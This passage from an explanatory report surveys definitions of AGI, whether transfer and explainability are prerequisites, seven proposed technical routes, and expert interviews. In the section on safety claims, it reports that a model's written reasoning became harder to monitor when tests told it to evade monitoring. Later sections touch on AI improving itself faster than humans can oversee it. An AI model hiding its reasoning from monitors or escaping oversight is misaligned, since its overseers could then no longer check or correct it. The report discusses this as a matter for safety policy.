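Chen and colleagues point out that people recognise intelligence in one another from behaviour alone, and they want machines judged the same way. The philosopher Tim Maudlin objected on the *Daily Nous* page that a big enough lookup table could in principle give the right reply to anything typed into it, yet nobody would call the table intelligent. He argued that when we judge another person intelligent, we also rely on knowing that they have a human brain and aren't cheating with a phone.

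Maudlin's table would have no transfer, since it would store a separate answer for every case. Anyone who agrees that the table isn't intelligent therefore thinks that AGI depends partly on how a system gets its answers, and transfer is a natural candidate for what the table lacks. That is the best argument for making transfer part of the definition. The argument doesn't apply to explainability, because anyone could look up exactly why the table gave a reply.

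Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus make a related argument in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, their reply to the *Nature* comment. They say that AGI originally meant flexible competence across many environments, including "transfer under novelty", and that people who announce its arrival have weakened the term. They also cite pigeons that learned to pick out photographs containing people, even when the photographs were new to them, though nobody concludes from this that pigeons reason flexibly.

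Their main evidence is an experiment in which people and language models judged the reliability of news sources. The two groups often reached the same verdict, but when the evidence was thin, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgment, while the models stayed confident. This shows that matching answers can conceal different ways of judging. But the researchers found the difference by observing behaviour, in this case expressed confidence, so the result supports more varied tests more than it supports looking inside the model.

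If behaviour can never be enough to show that a system is an AGI, people would need interpretability to recognise one, even if developers could build it without understanding how it works. None of the six claims gives interpretability this role.

### Ten abilities and a score

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) try to replace the argument over what "AGI" means with a measurement. They define AGI as an AI with at least the range and level of mental skill of "a well-educated adult". To decide what that involves, they use the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from over a century of research into how people's scores on different mental tests correlate.

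They take ten broad abilities from the theory, give each a weight of 10 per cent, and divide each into narrower ones. On-the-spot reasoning, for example, consists of deduction (2 per cent), induction (4), working out what other people know (2), planning (1) and adaptation (1). A system that passes everything scores 100 per cent, which they count as AGI. With no fixed set of questions, graders choose the best tests available and mark the answers themselves, so two graders may reach different totals.

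| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a text | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Work out a probability with dice | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip around flights and a meeting | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse it | 2% | 4% |
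| Long-term memory storage | Recall a story from the day before | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil, avoid inventing facts | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Find the way through a maze | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Say which of two notes is higher | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Draw circles quickly with a mouse | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

GPT-4 scored zero for on-the-spot reasoning, storing memories, vision and hearing. GPT-5 still scored zero for storing memories, and its next weakest ability was speed. GPT-5 also got none of the 4 per cent available for avoiding hallucinations.

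There seems to be no published total score for Astra. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (November 2026) still uses the scores that Hendrycks and colleagues gave a year earlier. Other evidence suggests where newer models would score higher. GPT-5 failed the adaptation item, which involves inferring a hidden sorting rule from being told "right" or "wrong", but Astra did something harder when it worked out the rules of games without instructions.

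It is less clear whether Astra has long-term memory. OpenAI says that in its programming tool, Codex, Astra can keep notes when a session grows too long for the model to read at once, and can search earlier parts of that session. A system that kept such notes from one day to the next could probably recall yesterday's story. But Hendrycks and colleagues regard very long prompts and external search as "capability contortions", in which one of a model's strengths masks a weakness, and they suggest that real long-term memory might adjust the model's weights as it gains experience. If notes don't count, a model with full marks for everything else would score 90 per cent.

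They use that case to warn against relying on the total, since such a model would have a kind of amnesia. They also compare intelligence to an engine limited by its weakest part, but that comparison fits badly with adding up scores. Multiplying the ten scores instead would give GPT-5 a zero. Weighting the scores equally is also a choice, and it means a deaf professor could lose up to ten points for hearing, as many as a model loses for being unable to remember anything it learns.

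Neither transfer nor explainability is among the ten abilities. On-the-spot reasoning comes closest to transfer, because it requires solving problems that old habits and methods alone won't solve. Storing memories would let a system keep what it learned, though not necessarily use it elsewhere. Hendrycks and colleagues also advise graders to rephrase questions in case a developer has trained a model on the test, which checks for generalisation in a small way. No item tests whether a system can report how it reached an answer, or whether people can understand its workings. The item on hallucinations covers facts that a model retrieves, and a model could pass it while giving a false account of its own reasoning.

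### What follows under each definition

The table applies each definition to the definitional and engineering claims about transfer and explainability. "Open" means that the definition and the evidence so far do not settle the claim.

| Definition of AGI | Has it arrived? | Transfer: definitional | Transfer: engineering | Explainability: definitional | Explainability: engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
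| Competence at almost any task people can put into words, including new ones (Agüera y Arcas and Norvig) | Yes, by 2023 | True | True by definition | False | False |
| Almost all human cognitive tasks (Chen and colleagues) | Yes, they argue | False | Open | False | False if they are right |
| Better than people at most economically valuable work (OpenAI's charter) | Brockman thinks so, but tests of real work suggest not | False | Open | False | False if he is right, otherwise open |
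| Full marks for ten abilities (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Not for GPT-5 | False, although new problems count | Open | False | Open |
| Flexible competence that transfers to the unfamiliar (Quattrociocchi and colleagues) | No | True | True by definition | False | Open |

None of the five definitions includes explainability. Anyone who thinks AGI should be defined to include it, as Świechowski does, needs a sixth definition, and can then deny that any opaque system is AGI, however well it performs. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig call this kind of criticism "prescriptive", because it sets requirements for how developers build a system as well as for what the system does. They reply that if the wrong systems pass a test, critics should improve the test. The engineering claim about explainability is an "empirical" criticism in their terms, a prediction that a method won't work, so building AGI with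 that method would refute it.

How much AGI's arrival would refute depends on how much explainability the developers had. Astra's developers could read some of its reasoning, and interpretability researchers had partial methods for studying such models. AGI's arrival would therefore show that it needs no more explainability than that, which would refute the claim that researchers must solve explainability first.

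The same reasoning gives a different result for transfer. If Astra is an AGI, then an AGI needs no better transfer than Astra has, which was enough for unfamiliar games but not for interpreting its own experiment. An AGI might still need some transfer, because every system proposed as an AGI has a good deal of it. But researchers would not need to solve transfer first, since much of the transfer in these systems was a by-product of predicting text.

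If instead the critics are right that AGI has not arrived, their case gives the claim about transfer some support but leaves the claim about explainability untested. Their complaints are about learning from little data, creativity, memory, reliability and transfer. Adding Bach's demand for efficient learning to any of the definitions would nearly make transfer part of it. Quattrociocchi and colleagues say that people attend to reasons and justification in a way that models don't, but they are criticising how models judge, not asking for a faithful report of the computation.

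Neither safety claim depends on whether AGI has arrived, because both are about what developers ought to do. Astra's release shows what ignoring the explainability claim would look like. OpenAI acknowledged at the launch that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's when the model was told to evade monitoring in tests, although it still seemed to have difficulty hiding the reasoning that complex tasks need. The company called the decline serious but released the model anyway, with other safeguards. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters that OpenAI would have to strengthen its monitoring, perhaps by tracking the model's internal activity or getting it to write out more of its reasoning. Anyone who holds the safety claim and agrees with Brockman that Astra is AGI would say OpenAI should have strengthened its monitoring before the release.

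## The technical routes to AGI that researchers propose

Researchers who think AGI has yet to arrive disagree about how to build it. Most of the attention goes to seven routes, which companies often combine. The leading language models, for instance, get their abilities from both text prediction and reinforcement learning. Some researchers expect transfer to appear by itself as models improve, while others want to design it in. Few researchers include explainability in their plans.

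### Scaling pretraining

Supporters of scaling expect networks to keep gaining abilities as they get larger and train on more data with more computation. Pretraining teaches a network to predict the next token in a large collection of text. A network can't reliably complete a chemistry paper or a computer program without learning some chemistry or programming, so better prediction should bring broader knowledge.

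Developers track this by measuring loss, also known as log-perplexity. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The network reads the first three words and gives every possible next token a probability. If "chocolate" gets 0.4, the loss on that token is the negative natural logarithm of 0.4, or about 0.92. A probability of 0.5 would lower the loss to about 0.69. The network's loss on a test text is the average loss over all the tokens in it.

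In 2020, the physicist Jared Kaplan and his colleagues found that loss falls predictably as developers use more computation. Their rule was roughly

$$L \propto C^{-0.05}$$

where $L$ is the loss and $C$ is the computation used in training. Ten times the computation cuts the loss by about 11 per cent, and each further step down costs more than the last. By this rule, going from a loss of 0.91 to 0.76 takes 37 times the computation, and falling by the same amount again takes another 81 times.

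Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, is one of the route's main backers and recently published the best evidence for it. His *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) gives the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed sample of the company's own code that it kept out of training. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. An unreleased model has reached 0.732, according to the Taiwanese news report *OpenAI公開內部模型數據0.732 首席科學家示警AI最快2027年加速自我研發* (自由時報, 2026). In Raschka's terms, the typical probability given to the right token has risen from 37 per cent with GPT-3.5 to 48 per cent with the unreleased model.

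Even a gain this small could matter. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), OpenAI's models began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics at a loss of about 0.76. Pachocki expects more transformative abilities at 0.68 to 0.70.

Pretraining loss has also begun to fall faster. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the figures for 13 models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Standard scaling laws would have suggested a slowdown.

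More computation alone is unlikely to explain the new pace. Under the 2020 rule, developers starting from a loss of 0.8 would need about 77 times as much computation after one year to keep it up, and nobody can build data centres that quickly. This estimate is rough because the rule came from much older models and different text.

Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve and wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than $10^{26}$ operations to train. Outside estimates for GPT-4, released in 2023, are around $2 \times 10^{25}$, so those Claude models took at most about five times as much computation as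 a model from three years earlier.

This makes it hard to tell whether scaling or new ideas are responsible for the gains. The networks still learn by predicting text, as GPT-3 did, so a supporter of scaling can say that the approach hasn't changed. A critic can reply that the gains came from inventions, and that the old method would not have produced them at any scale. Computation also helps researchers find these inventions, because they have to test many ideas to find one that works. Kaplan still calls computation "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Raschka would like to see OpenAI's losses plotted against training computation instead of dates, which would help separate the two causes.

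OpenAI's figures also have weaknesses as evidence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the sample of code is small, and that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which may affect the comparison. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape is an artefact of the measurement, which Mowshowitz doubts but doesn't rule out.

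The main objection to scaling is that a model's loss doesn't predict which abilities it will gain. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, as saying that nobody predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. The loss curve therefore can't be used to predict when models will show good judgment in open-ended work. Ilya Sutskever, whose early confidence in scaling influenced many others, now thinks that models generalise too poorly for further scaling to be enough.

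Proponents of scaling treat transfer as a by-product and explainability as unnecessary for capability. Pachocki acknowledges that pretraining is "a much simpler and less interpretable process" than ordinary software design. But he wants companies to agree on limits, based partly on loss, that none of them will cross until they can better understand and monitor their models. He therefore accepts a version of the claim that explainability is needed for safety, but rejects the claim that it is needed to build AGI.

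### Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks

Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's pretraining barely improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. The models became far more capable in that time, mostly because of what OpenAI did after pretraining.

Much of that work was reinforcement learning. In one common version, a model attempts a mathematics problem eight times, and a program checks the answers. Suppose two attempts are right and get a reward of 1, while the other six get 0. The average reward is 0.25, so the right attempts are 0.75 above average and the wrong ones 0.25 below. Training makes each step of the right attempts more likely, and each step of the wrong ones less likely, in proportion to these differences. If all eight attempts fail, the model learns nothing, so the method needs problems that the model can already sometimes solve.

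Developers train agents in a similar way. An agent is a model that works through a long task by running programs, searching files or browsing the web, and it may get its reward only at the end. All the leading companies now train models like this.

Comparing models with similar losses shows how much the later training adds. The figures below come from oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's article. The last column is an index of general capability that Anthropic uses.

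| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

OpenAI trained o1 and o3 to reason at length before answering. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than either but scored lower on the index.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated the same effect in models whose weights anyone can download. Among reasoning models whose base models predicted text equally well, scores on Epoch AI's capabilities index still rose an estimated 52 per cent as fast as those of the best such models overall, with a plausible range of 35 to 75 per cent. Ivanov isn't sure that the result applies to the leading closed models.

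One objection is that a model may improve only at the kinds of task it practises. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up around the time reasoning models appeared, but not on an index built from WeirdML V2. This benchmark allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests, as one possible explanation, that reinforcement learning has not focused on such conditions.

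AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, beat top players after the equivalent of 200 years of practice. But Sublime (2024) notes in *The AI Race* that it could at first play only one of the game's three races and only on maps it knew, whereas even a weak human player has no trouble with a new map. Current models start with far more general knowledge than AlphaStar had, so the same failure may not recur on the same scale.

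Jerry Tworek was once one of this route's firmest believers. At OpenAI, he thought large-scale reinforcement learning was the last missing piece, and in 2024 he expected that AGI might come in 2025. He now says this approach did not lead to AGI. 机器之心's *离开OpenAI和Google后，两位大模型核心负责人决定卷下一代架构* (2026) reports on an interview with Tworek and Rohan Anil, who helped lead pretraining for Google's Gemini models. After leaving the large labs, the two founded Core Automation to look for a new architecture.

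Tworek complains that researchers design training tasks and tests around the same abilities, so scores rise without models becoming equally reliable outside the laboratory. When a model fails at something new, researchers collect examples of the failure and retrain it, which he sees as the researchers doing the learning instead of the model. A model can learn from its prompt, but only as much as the prompt can hold. Continuing to adjust its weights takes a lot of data and can erase old skills. He wants an architecture with a built-in way to learn from a few experiences and retain what it learns.

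He doubts that reinforcement learning can fill this role by itself. It resembles how someone learns to kick a football, by trying, watching where the ball goes and adjusting. But someone learning mathematics may read a definition and think about it until it makes sense, without any reward or thousands of attempts.

Anil objects instead to the limited depth of current models. Information passes through a fixed number of layers, usually between a few dozen and a hundred, before a model produces its next token, and a hard problem may need more steps than that. Writing out a chain of thought provides more steps, because each new token allows another pass through the network, but Anil considers this a slow and compute-intensive workaround. If he and Tworek find an architecture that does more of its reasoning internally, it will have less need to write that reasoning down, so it might be better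 at learning and harder to monitor.

Developers who rely on reinforcement learning hope that what models learn on checkable tasks will transfer to other work, as Benjamin Todd predicts, but they don't build in a mechanism for it. Reinforcement learning has also produced readable reasoning as a useful by-product, though this is fading. This matters for Pachocki's proposed limits. According to oaoage, Kaplan objects that capping pretraining loss would push developers towards reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous.

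### Learned world models

Hannas and colleagues cite Yann LeCun among those who think that no amount of computation, feedback or extra kinds of data will give language models general intelligence. LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks and led AI research at Meta for years, left the company at the end of 2025 and founded AMI Labs to pursue an alternative.

His design has a separate part that predicts what will happen next in the world. One network, the encoder $E$, turns a video frame $x$ into a summary. A second, the predictor $P$, takes this summary and an action $a$ and guesses the summary of the later frame $y$. Training reduces the error

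$$\lVert P(E(x), a) - E(y) \rVert^2$$

Predicting summaries instead of pixels lets the system ignore detail that nobody could predict. A kitchen robot needs to know that a pan of water will boil over, but not where each bubble will appear. However, an encoder could reduce the prediction error to zero by giving every frame the same summary, and it would learn nothing. Developers therefore have to add something to the training that keeps the summaries informative.

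To act, the system generates several possible sequences of actions, predicts the result of each, and carries out the one whose predicted result is closest to its goal. A new goal doesn't require new training, since the same predictions apply.

The best evidence comes from robots. In 2025, LeCun's colleagues at Meta trained a model called V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of internet video, and then on less than 62 hours of recordings of a robot arm. The model could control arms in two laboratories that had supplied none of its training data, picking up and placing unfamiliar objects in 65 to 80 per cent of attempts. This shows transfer from watching video to controlling a robot, though moving an object across a table is a short and simple task.

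Critics question whether this separate part is necessary, because Astra's notes on its games suggest that ordinary networks can learn world models without one. LeCun's supporters can answer that a game with a small grid and fixed rules is much easier to model than a kitchen.

Transfer is a central aim of this route, but explainability isn't, because the summaries are long lists of numbers whose meaning the network learns on its own. People write the goal that the system plans towards, so they can see what its choices are meant to achieve, even if they can't follow the predictions behind them.

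### Program search and adaptation at test time

François Chollet thinks that intelligence is the ability to learn new tasks efficiently, and he doubts that a network with fixed weights can do this well. Hannas and colleagues quote his complaint that language models have "sucked the oxygen out of the room". In January 2025, he and Mike Knoop announced Ndea, a company that would develop an approach based on searching for programs.

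A short program can capture a rule from very few examples. Three pairs of coloured grids are too few to set the millions of weights in a neural network, but they may be enough to single out the program "find the largest shape and turn it red". Finding that program is hard because, with 50 basic operations to choose from, there are almost $10^{17}$ programs of ten steps. If a neural network could guess the three most likely operations for each step, only 59,049 programs would remain, and a computer could test all of them against the examples in moments.

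A related method changes the network's weights while it works on a problem. Given three example grids, the software makes hundreds of variations by rotating and recolouring them, briefly trains the network on these, and then uses it to generate an answer. The software restores the original weights before the next problem, so the network doesn't retain what it learned.

Program search has already produced new mathematics. In 2023, Google DeepMind's FunSearch used a language model to propose changes to a program, ran each version, and fed the best ones back to the model to improve. It looked for the largest set of points in a grid, with three positions along each dimension, such that no three points lie on a line. In eight dimensions, the largest known set had 496 points, and FunSearch found a program that produced a set of 512. The Tycho system's simulations of the ARC-AGI-3 games also show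 that writing and testing programs is useful.

FunSearch worked because a computer could count the points and check the lines. Legal arguments and research plans have no such test, so this route, like reinforcement learning, has difficulty with tasks that require judgment. Astra's near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 also casts doubt on the need for special search machinery, although Chollet could point out that Astra wrote something close to a program for each game.

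Efficient transfer is the whole purpose of the route. Explainability is partly a by-product, since a person can read a short program and see why it gives its answer. That advantage disappears if the program is very long, and it doesn't apply to the brief retraining, which only changes the weights slightly.

### Combining neural networks with symbolic reasoning

Gary Marcus has argued for decades that neural networks need to be combined with symbolic systems, in which explicit rules operate on variables that can stand for any value. A person who knows the rule for addition can apply it to numbers of any length, but GPT-3 got most four-digit sums wrong.

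Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, from 2024, shows how symbolic rules and a language model can work together. Its symbolic half starts with the facts of a geometry problem and deduces everything that follows from them. If that isn't enough for a proof, the language model suggests an extra point or line, and the deduction starts again. Suppose the task is to prove that a triangle with two equal sides has two equal angles. The rules don't produce a proof until the model suggests marking the midpoint of the third side. A line from there to the opposite corner splits the triangle into two with matching sides, so the angles are equal. AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, close to the average for a gold medallist.

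Several Chinese researchers favour some version of this approach. Zhang Bo's third generation of AI would combine knowledge with data. Zhang Yaqin, a former president of the search company Baidu, told Chinese media that developers should explore combining large models with the first principles of the physical world and with knowledge graphs, which store facts as explicit links between things. Hannas and colleagues report his complaints that language models compute inefficiently, don't truly understand the physical world, and have trouble with the way they divide text into tokens.

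Critics of symbolic methods usually cite *The Bitter Lesson*, a 2019 essay by Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton argued that researchers keep building human knowledge into their systems, and that general methods that use more computation keep overtaking those systems. Symbolic rules also need precise facts. A program can deduce a great deal from "these two sides are equal", but much less from "the tenant behaved reasonably".

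Recent successes don't settle the argument, because both sides can claim them. When Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, Lean, a symbolic program, checked every step. Marcus can call that a hybrid system. His opponents can say that Claude is a neural network that learned to use a tool, as people do, without anyone needing to build a symbolic component into its architecture.

This route has the strongest link to explainability, which is a design goal for many of its backers. Sublime, who considers neural networks a poor basis for AGI, praises older chess programs because people can understand why they chose a move. But people can understand such programs only in part. IBM's Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second when it beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, so a person could check any one of its rules but not follow the whole search. In a hybrid, the network also stays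 opaque. Anyone can check AlphaGeometry's proof, but the proof doesn't show why the model suggested the midpoint. Transfer is also a goal, since an explicit rule applies wherever its conditions hold.

### Brain-inspired and embodied AI

Brain-inspired researchers copy features of biological brains that ordinary neural networks leave out. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences builds on spiking neural networks, whose units send brief pulses and stay silent in between. Each unit stores charge, loses some of it over time, and fires when the charge reaches a threshold. For example, a unit that keeps 90 per cent of its charge at each step, receives 0.3 more, and fires at 1 would reach 0.3, 0.57, 0.81 and then 1.03, so it would fire on the fourth step and reset. Stronger input would make it fire sooner, so the timing of the pulses carries information. Silent units also use little energy on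 suitable chips.

Embodied AI learns by acting in a physical or simulated environment. Many Chinese scientists want to combine it with ideas based on the brain. Hannas and colleagues collected their views for a January 2025 report by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University.

Zeng took the strictest position, saying that AI would be "truly meaningful and beneficial to humans" only if it mirrored the structure of the brain and the way evolution works. Huang Tiejun, the founder of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, described three paths: large models trained on data, embodied models trained by reinforcement learning, and emulation of the brain. He agreed that larger models would keep improving, but thought AGI would need all three. Xu Bo, who directs the Institute of Automation at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and the neuroscientist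 Pu Muming expected language models to develop towards AGI by interacting with an environment. They suggested replacing the standard training method, which sends errors backwards through the whole network, with learning rules closer to those of real neurons.

Tang Jie founded Zhipu, one of China's main developers of language models. He thought scaling could still go much further, but that human-level AI must be embodied in the world. He added that a machine need not work like a brain, even if studying the brain helps people design it.

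All these statements date from before 2025, when models had produced nothing like the recent proofs in mathematics, so they are a poor guide to what the scientists think now. Hannas and colleagues themselves wrote that there was no theoretical basis for believing that reasoning would emerge from better text prediction. That judgment has aged badly because, although there may still be no good theory, models trained first on text prediction and then with reinforcement learning now reason well enough to solve famous problems. The complaints about the physical world have held up better, because a system that can prove theorems may still be unable to cook in an unfamiliar kitchen.

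The Chinese state supported several routes at once. In May 2023, Beijing's city government called for work on large models and for "exploring new paths" to AGI, including embodied and brain-inspired systems. In March 2024, Wu Zhaohui, a vice president of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, said China must pursue AGI in multiple ways. A month later, the government of Haidian, a Beijing district with 1,300 AI companies, issued a three-year plan for embodied AI that included humanoid robots.

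Hannas and colleagues feared that American companies were relying too heavily on one method. They compared China's position to its early investment in solar panels, at least three quarters of which are now made there. The comparison is limited because solar panels already worked when China began to invest, whereas nobody knows whether brain-inspired AI will lead to AGI. They also found 63 relevant papers by Chinese researchers since 2021 and picked out 24 that addressed the weaknesses of language models. These papers show serious interest in alternatives, but not how common that interest was or whether the alternatives worked.

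The best evidence for the brain-inspired route is historical. Hannas and colleagues point out that deep learning borrowed from the brain's visual system, that reinforcement learning borrowed from the way animals learn from rewards, and that AlphaGo combined the two. The main objection is that nobody knows which features of the brain matter. Spiking networks can also do a far narrower range of tasks than language models.

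These researchers treat transfer and continual learning as design goals, since people and animals are good at both. Their views on explainability are mixed. Song-Chun Zhu counts opacity among the faults of language models, and Zheng Qinghua, the president of Tongji University, complained that such models can't identify when or why they are wrong. But a faithful copy of a brain could be as hard to understand as a brain. Hannas and colleagues suspect that the Chinese government has its own reason to prefer alternatives, because it finds opaque models hard to control and censor. Zhu proposes building explicit values into the system, which would address that worry without making its computations easier to read.

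### AI that automates AI research

The last route leaves the choice of method to AI systems. Agents would propose changes to how developers train models, write the code, run the experiments and keep what works. The improved models would then do the next round of research better, and might discover any of the other routes or one that nobody has thought of.

Pachocki thinks this could begin soon. He saw results in mathematics arrive in quick succession once models were good enough, and wrote that a similar "avalanche" of advances in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, argues that AI research is intellectually easier than proving the Riemann hypothesis, so models are already clever enough to automate all of it. He thinks they lack only specialist know-how, engineering and experiments. 虎嗅网's *OpenAI首席科学家称深度学习研究或于2027年前后出现「雪崩式」加速* (2026) reports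 both views.

The same article reports that at OpenAI, among research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the share that agents could complete unaided rose from 23 to 46 per cent between March and October 2026. Some OpenAI researchers said that key ideas in the pretraining of GPT-6.2 Astra came out of discussions with Codex, the company's programming agent.

METR examined the same question at Anthropic and found that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier (AP, 2026). But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders therefore can't check the central reasoning.

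They can question one part of it. METR attributed 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI itself. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that the true share is below half, because a company whose researchers become more productive will also buy more computation for their experiments. He uses a model in which

$$\text{pace of progress} \propto \text{labour}^{0.55} \times \text{computation}^{0.45}$$

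where labour includes the work of both people and AI. To make progress 1.9 times as fast through labour alone, a company would need 3.2 times as much of it. If computation for experiments grows too, multiplying both by 1.9 has the same effect. Data on how companies divide their computation would help to settle the matter, and Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing such data regularly.

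Tadepalli's point is also the main objection to Wang. However capable the agents are, they have to wait for experiments to finish, and a company has a limited number of chips. Models are also still bad at choosing research questions and interpreting results, as Epoch AI found with Astra's pilot experiment, so a laboratory full of such agents could waste a lot of computation on poor ideas. But much of AI research has a clear score, such as pretraining loss, and models improve fastest at this kind of work.

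This route does not require solving transfer or explainability first. If AGI needs better transfer, the agents might find out how to produce it, though they would first need enough transfer of their own to do original research. Explainability could get worse, because agents may invent training methods faster than people can study them. Kaplan writes that developers must not let AI improve itself without human oversight. He and Pachocki work for rival companies on the fastest routes. They agree that understanding should come before some further steps, although neither thinks those steps would fail without it.

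The table sets out how each route treats the two supposed prerequisites.

| Route | Main backers | Best evidence | Main objection | Transfer | Explainability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling pretraining | OpenAI and other leading companies | Loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 | Loss doesn't reveal which abilities will follow | By-product | Unnecessary for capability |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | All the leading companies | Large gains between models with similar losses | Weak gains on work that developers don't train for | Hoped-for by-product | Fading by-product |
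| Learned world models | LeCun | Robots handled new objects after little robot training | Ordinary networks may learn world models anyway | Design goal | Mostly unnecessary |
| Program search and adaptation at test time | Chollet | New mathematical results from searching programs | Needs a way to test each candidate | Design goal | By-product when programs are short |
| Neural networks with symbolic reasoning | Marcus, Zhang Bo, Zhang Yaqin | Proofs in geometry at olympiad level | General methods have often overtaken built-in knowledge | Design goal | Design goal for many |
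| Brain-inspired and embodied AI | Zeng, Huang, Xu | Earlier ideas from the brain led to deep reinforcement learning | Nobody knows which features of the brain matter | Design goal | Mixed |
| AI that automates AI research | OpenAI, Wang | Agents' success on short research tasks doubled in seven months | Limited computation and poor judgment | Left to the agents | Unnecessary for capability |

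## What interviews and surveys show about the disagreement over routes

Backers of the seven routes have seen much the same results but draw opposite conclusions. In 2019 and early 2020, Carla Zoe Cremer, a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, interviewed 25 experts to find out why. Surveys of AI researchers usually ask for dates or probabilities, which show how much people disagree but not their reasons.

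### Twenty-five experts on the limits of deep learning

Cremer asked her interviewees, among other things, what deep learning would never be able to do and whether they saw limitations that others missed. Fifteen of them worked in machine learning or computer science, and the rest in philosophy, psychology, mathematics, neuroscience and engineering. She chose them for the variety of their arguments, so her study can't show how common any view is.

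She avoided the term AGI because people use it loosely. The interviews were about "high-level machine intelligence", which she defined as performing like an average adult on tests of the mental abilities needed for economically relevant tasks. A group of specialised programs could together meet this definition, so it doesn't require transfer.

Cremer's full study, published in 2021, listed 40 limitations that the interviewees had named. A year earlier, *Canaries in Technology Mines*, by Cremer and Whittlestone, had defined 34 of them, apparently from the same interviews. The earlier list includes both supposed prerequisites for AGI, with transfer appearing as "cross-domain generalization". Interpretability is included so that researchers can understand a network's internal dynamics well enough to manipulate them. This purpose is closer to the engineering claim than to the safety claim, and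 nothing on the list requires a system to explain itself.

The list includes every limitation that at least one person named. It also contains conscious experience and the ability to choose a network's architecture automatically, which few people would call essential to matching human work. The list is better evidence of what experts were worried about than of what AGI requires.

The interviews ended before GPT-3 came out, and parts of the list were soon out of date. Models can now write grammatical sentences, follow the characters in a long story, answer open-ended questions about pictures and find mathematical proofs. One critic thought that progress had made the study obsolete. Cremer disagreed, because no interviewee's position had depended on a few papers alone. The items about learning over time support her view, since continual learning was on the list in 2020 and the leading models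 still lack it.

### Which capabilities might come first

Cremer and Whittlestone also tried to work out which capabilities would lead to others, which bears on whether explainability and transfer learning must come first. They drew a map with an arrow from one capability to another wherever progress on the first would make progress on the second more likely. For example, they suggested that forming abstract concepts helps a system account for things it can't observe, which helps it reason about causes. A capability with many outgoing arrows would act like a canary in a coal mine, because progress on it would be an early warning that many other advances might follow.

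Two capabilities had far more outgoing arrows than the rest. One was the use of symbol-like representations, which are abstract, separate pieces that a network can recombine. The map connects these to grammar, mathematical reasoning, concept formation and memory. The other was flexible memory, the ability to store knowledge, recognise when it applies and reuse it. It would help with continual learning, drawing analogies, and handling rewards that arrive long after the action that earned them. Neither cross-domain generalisation nor interpretability was a canary.

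The map is preliminary because Cremer and Whittlestone drew it themselves instead of asking a group of experts. Later progress only partly fits it. Models became good at grammar and mathematics before they had a lasting memory, as one would expect from the map, which connects those skills mainly to the other canary. But models also nearly mastered the ARC-AGI-2 grid puzzles, which require something like analogy. Flexible memory may help with analogies, but models evidently didn't need it first.

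### Five questions that divide optimists and pessimists

Few of Cremer's interviewees gave a definite yes or no, and they differed mainly in their confidence. The optimists thought it plausible that researchers had already found all the basic insights, and that steady improvements and more computation would therefore be enough. They also thought trial and error could succeed without a much better theory of deep learning.

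The pessimists thought essential insights were missing. They doubted that trial and error could lead researchers to a goal as poorly defined as human-level intelligence, and they complained that nobody had a scientific understanding of how deep learning worked. Their view is a milder version of Deutsch's argument, and it means the engineering claim about interpretability has some support among working scientists.

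Cremer then looked for issues that each side cited in its own favour, and picked out five.

| Issue | The question | What later evidence has done |
|---|---|---|
| Abstraction | Do neural networks form abstract representations effectively? | Moved towards the optimists, as networks contain features for ideas such as "Texas" and models have produced proofs with new ideas |
| Generalisation | Is the networks' ability to generalise a reason for optimism? | Moved both ways, with success at unfamiliar games and weak results in open-ended work |
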